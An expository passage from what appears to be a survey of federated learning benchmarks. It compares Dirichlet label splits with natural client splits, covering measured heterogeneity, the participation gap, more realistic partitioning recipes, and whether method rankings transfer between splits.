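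The main objection to label splits is that they leave out other differences between real clients. A Dirichlet split changes how many cat images each client has, for example, but every client's cat images are a random sample from the same pool. A natural split keeps each example with the person, device or institution that produced it. According to the review by Nguyen and colleagues, such clients combine very unequal sizes, missing classes, inputs that vary along with the labels, and traces of the equipment. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* adds that Dirichlet recipes draw all clients from one random process, which may not fit a population of dissimilar groups. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using natural clients wherever possible, alongside a Dirichlet split.

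Some papers call a label split realistic without comparing it with anything real. In *Modeling and Analyzing Non-IID Data in Federated Learning based ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, Cantoro, Shumba and colleagues used FedArtML to divide heartbeat data among four small computers. Accuracy was 90.4% on the IID split, 90.1% at moderate skew and 90.2% at the strongest skew. They conclude that federated learning is robust, but their strongest skew had a Hellinger distance of only 0.34, and FedAvg hardly loses accuracy in that range on most datasets. They also write that real clients typically hold individual patients' data, but they did not test a split by patient.

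### How far apart real clients are

In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured three datasets that come already divided among clients. Two are the skin-lesion set from *FLamby*, a suite of seven healthcare datasets with natural splits, and FEMNIST, the handwriting set from the LEAF benchmark. The third contains photographs of objects from four sources, such as Amazon and a webcam. The table compares these with their Dirichlet splits of two other image datasets among ten clients. The label distance is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between clients, which cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. The feature distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between clients' image features, which come from a pretrained network.

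| Split | Label distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 6 clients | 0.115 | 0.027 |
| Objects, 4 image sources | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| FEMNIST, 3,550 writers | 0.130 | 0.043 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.006 |
| Food101, Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 0.587 | 0.011 |

The natural clients differ much less in their labels than the Dirichlet clients do, and more in their images. The datasets are not the same, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in label distance is large. For many equally common classes, two clients drawn from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$ have an average divergence of about

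$$\ln 2-\psi(2\alpha+1)+\psi(\alpha+1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. This gives 0.56 at alpha = 0.1, close to the measured values. A divergence of 0.13, as on FEMNIST, corresponds to an alpha of about 1.6. Part of FEMNIST's distance is also sampling noise, because each writer contributes few images. The most popular alpha in the literature, 0.1, is therefore far more severe in its labels than any of these three natural splits.

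### Photographs split by user and by place

Other real federations are at the opposite extreme. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) splits 120,300 photographs of 1,203 species among the 9,275 people who took them, and 164,172 photographs of 2,028 landmarks among 1,262 Wikipedia contributors. It also splits the species photographs by location, dividing the map into smaller and smaller cells until none holds more than a set number of images. Four limits, from 30,000 down to 100, produced between 11 and 3,606 clients. Researchers can therefore adjust a split based on real geography, as they can adjust alpha in an artificial one.

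"Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution" measured severity as the sum of the absolute differences between a client's class shares and the overall ones, which is twice the total variation distance and can reach 2. Accuracy relative to centralised training fell as this distance grew. The trend was similar to the one on its Dirichlet splits of CIFAR, but noisier. This supports the general direction of artificial severity curves. But smaller geographic cells also mean more clients with less data each. A client with 100 photographs of 1,203 equally common species has a distance of at least $2(1-100/1203)$, or 1.83, even if the photographs are picked at random. The average when the photographs are split by user is also 1.83, so much of that distance may reflect how few photographs each person has.

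The study also partly tests whether a method's advantage on artificial splits carries over to natural clients. In earlier work by the same researchers, server momentum (FedAvgM) raised accuracy by as much as 47 points on equal-sized Dirichlet clients. The table gives accuracy on natural clients, in percent, after 5,000 rounds starting from a pretrained network. "Equal work" means that every chosen client trained on 256 images per round, however many it held, and the server picked large clients more often.

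| Natural split | Clients per round | Equal work | FedAvg | FedAvgM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species by place, 135 clients | 10 | no | 48.7 | 45.0 |
| Species by place, 135 clients | 10 | yes | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Species by user | 10 | no | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Species by user | 10 | yes | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Species by user | 100 | yes | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| Landmarks by user | 100 | no | 53.4 | 65.0 |

Centralised training reached 57.9% on the species dataset and 67.1% on the landmark dataset. Momentum (FedAvgM) helped considerably on the landmark dataset. On the species dataset, it helped only after the researchers evened out the clients' work, so anyone testing on equal-sized clients would have expected a gain that did not appear with the original uneven workloads. The client learning rate was generally 0.01 both with and without momentum, which made FedAvgM's effective rate ten times higher. Tuning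 the rate separately for each method might change the comparison.

Hsu and colleagues also tested a correction for label skew that multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its class's share in the target data to that class's share at the client. The correction assumes that images of a class look alike at every client. It improved FedAvg by about two points on the landmark data, but on the species data it helped in one of four settings and hurt in three.

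### The gap that label splits do not reproduce

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, introduced the participation gap, the extra loss on clients that took no part in training. They held out some clients entirely and part of every other client's data, then compared the model's performance on the two held-out sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

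| Task | Clients | Participating | Absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Writers | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| Digits and letters | Writers | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| Shakespeare, next character | Roles | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | Users | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, by appearance | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Artificial, by appearance | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |

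The gaps between natural clients are small in percentage points, though on the digits the error rate nearly triples, from 0.4% to 1.1%. Centralized training on the participants' pooled data produced gaps of similar size, so the gaps come more from the data than from the federated algorithm.

When Yuan and colleagues divided the digits with a Dirichlet label split, labels differed more between clients than they did between the real writers, but the participation gap almost vanished. It was also minimal on label splits of CIFAR. This happens because a label split gives each client a random sample of the same pool of images for each class. If the model is right on a share $a_c$ of the images of class $c$, a client with class shares $q_c$ has an expected accuracy of $\sum_c q_c a_c$, whether or not it took part in training. Participants and newcomers draw their class shares from the same distribution,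 so with many clients their average accuracies agree. Label splits therefore miss the unfamiliar handwriting that real newcomers bring.

Their alternative, semantic partitioning, groups images by appearance within each class:

1. Turn the images of each class into features with a pretrained network, and cluster them into groups.
2. Match each group with the most similar groups from the other classes, and give each matched bundle to one client.

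The recipe clusters images within each class because clustering the whole dataset at once would mostly recover the classes. It reproduced the gap on CIFAR, but CIFAR has no real clients, so nobody can check whether the gap is the right size. The evidence from handwriting is better, since the variety of images within each semantic client closely matched the variety within each real writer's images.

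A score for newcomers on a label split is therefore likely to be too optimistic. Morafah and colleagues found lower scores for newcomers on label splits, but this may come from training on fewer clients. Theoretical work has also largely neglected newcomers. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning*, most studies of generalisation consider only new data from participating clients.

### Recipes that aim to be more realistic

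Several methods apply the Dirichlet draw to more than a flat list of classes. The *Field Guide* describes one for datasets whose classes form a hierarchy, such as CIFAR-100, in which a client can favour a broad category and then particular classes within it. Arisdakessian, Wehbi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Level Dirichlet Framework for Heterogeneous Federated Network*, cluster the examples by their features and make one Dirichlet draw over the clusters and another within them, so clients can differ in the kind of images they hold as well as in the classes.

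Nguyen and colleagues describe another approach, a proposal to learn a mixture of Dirichlet distributions from the class counts in live deployments and draw simulated clients from it. A mixture can represent several dissimilar groups of clients, which addresses the *Field Guide*'s objection, but it still describes only the labels.

Siomos and colleagues propose two recipes that need no labels. The geometric split extracts image features with a pretrained network and groups the images into one cluster per client. Its only severity setting is the number of clients. The semantic split, which differs from Yuan and colleagues' recipe of that name, uses AI models to describe each image by criteria such as cuisine or lighting. Each client draws Dirichlet preferences for each criterion, and the product of the matching preferences is the client's weight for an image. With two clients, if A gives "Italian"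 a weight of 0.6 and "dim lighting" 0.5, and B gives them 0.3 and 0.2, a dimly lit Italian dish has weights of 0.30 and 0.06, so it goes to A with probability 0.83.

Harder splits are not necessarily more realistic. When Siomos and colleagues re-split the three natural datasets geometrically, with the same number of clients, the feature distance was 7 to 21 times that of the real clients. The semantic split's alpha is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. On Tiny ImageNet, FedAvg performed slightly better at alpha = 0.1 than at alpha = 1 with both 5 and 20 clients.

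Their most useful experiment for choosing a recipe gave each client all the images with one value of a single criterion. On Tiny ImageNet, FedAvg scored 7.0 points lower with a split by main object than with a random split, and 2.5 points lower with a split by time. Differences between clients do the most harm when they are related to what the model has to predict, which may be why added noise often barely changes the scores on image datasets.

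### Whether the rankings carry over

Siomos and colleagues also compared seven methods on three artificial splits of Tiny ImageNet among ten clients. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the methods, over three seeds. FedSAM changes local training to look for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the model increase the loss only slightly.

| Method | Random start: label | Semantic | Geometric | Pretrained: label | Semantic | Geometric |
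|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 33.0 | 35.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 42.1 |
| FedProx | 33.1 | 35.0 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 43.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 33.2 | 35.9 | 24.5 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 40.9 |
| FedNova | 32.9 | 33.8 | 20.0 | 54.2 | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| FedSAM | 30.2 | 32.7 | 26.0 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 45.7 |

When training started from random weights, FedSAM ranked last of the seven methods on the label split and first on the geometric split. SCAFFOLD ranked first on the label and semantic splits and sixth on the geometric split. The rank correlation between the label and semantic splits was 0.75 from random weights and 0.46 from pretrained weights. Between the label and geometric splits, it was -0.57 from random weights and 0.18 from pretrained weights. With seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so these four correlations are weak evidence. FedSAM's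 lead on the geometric split is more convincing, because it is several times the variation between seeds with both random and pretrained weights.

The ranking therefore depends on the kind of artificial split. Siomos and colleagues compared the natural datasets only by distance and did not train the seven methods on them, so their results do not show which split predicts a real federation. The ranking from label splits may be the better guide in some cases, since SCAFFOLD came first there and in both hospital federations that Tertulino and colleagues tested.

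Many studies use both artificial and real splits, but on different datasets. *FedCompass* (2023) uses a Dirichlet-based split alongside two of *FLamby*'s hospital datasets, and *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) applies Dirichlet splits to CIFAR-10, wine and text data but divides retinal images by hospital. If methods rank differently across the splits in such a study, the cause could be the dataset or the split. A direct test would divide one dataset by its real clients and again by a Dirichlet draw with the same client sizes, then tune and run the same methods on both. FEMNIST would be suitable, and the test is easy enough to run that its absence from these studies is surprising.

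### When the users differ from all the clients

The eventual users may also differ from all the clients, as in the two-class example from Xie and colleagues, which was one of their four CIFAR-10 settings. In a second setting, the target users needed five classes. If the needed classes are equally common, the total variation distance from the clients to the target is 0.8 with two classes and 0.5 with five, although the distance between clients is close to zero in both settings. In the third, some clients matched the target's classes and the rest held only other classes. In the fourth, every client had its own Dirichlet mix at alpha = 0.1.

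Selecting clients whose labels resembled the target's could not work in the first two settings, because all the clients looked alike, and the method kept choosing the same few. It became informative when some clients clearly matched the target. Experimenters who expect a mismatch between the clients and the target should therefore report the distance from the pooled clients to the target as well as the distance between clients.

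### Severity tests for language models

Text often has natural clients, such as the Stack Overflow users above, but most collections for fine-tuning large language models have no user names and no classes. So when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions, they skewed the split by question "type". The eight types record each question's source dataset and how it was rewritten. They drew Dirichlet mixes over the types at alpha = 0.5 for four clients, all of which trained in each of 20 rounds.

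The paper describes this level as severe, but how severe it is depends on the number of classes. For the mathematics questions, the effective number of classes per client is about 3.3 of the eight question types (42%), so "moderate" would be a fairer description. The same alpha gives 1.3 of two classes (67%) on the paper's yes-or-no language tasks and about 116 of 345 (34%) on its image data.

All eight methods scored lower on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, than they did with an IID split. Training the full weight matrices lost 2.7 points (from 35.0% to 32.3%), and the other methods lost between 0.8 and 5.1. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two independent scores near 40% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Skew probably caused some of the loss, since every method's score fell, but the differences between the losses are too small to rank the methods.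 On MATH, a harder test, every method scored below 6% even with the IID split, so a loss would be hard to detect.

Peng and colleagues suggest that pretraining made the model robust on these tasks. The small losses could also come from a mild split, or from splitting by a label that has little to do with what the clients must learn. Two clients with differently reworded versions of the same kinds of problem may update the model in much the same direction. Testing more levels of severity, including one with a single question type per client, and scoring each question type separately would help to separate these explanations.

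Splitting text by topic would probably be a harder test. The topics could come from the embedding recipes, which cluster the questions and treat each cluster as a class, although Siomos and colleagues have tested theirs only on images. The number of clusters would then be part of the severity setting, so a paper would have to report it along with alpha.
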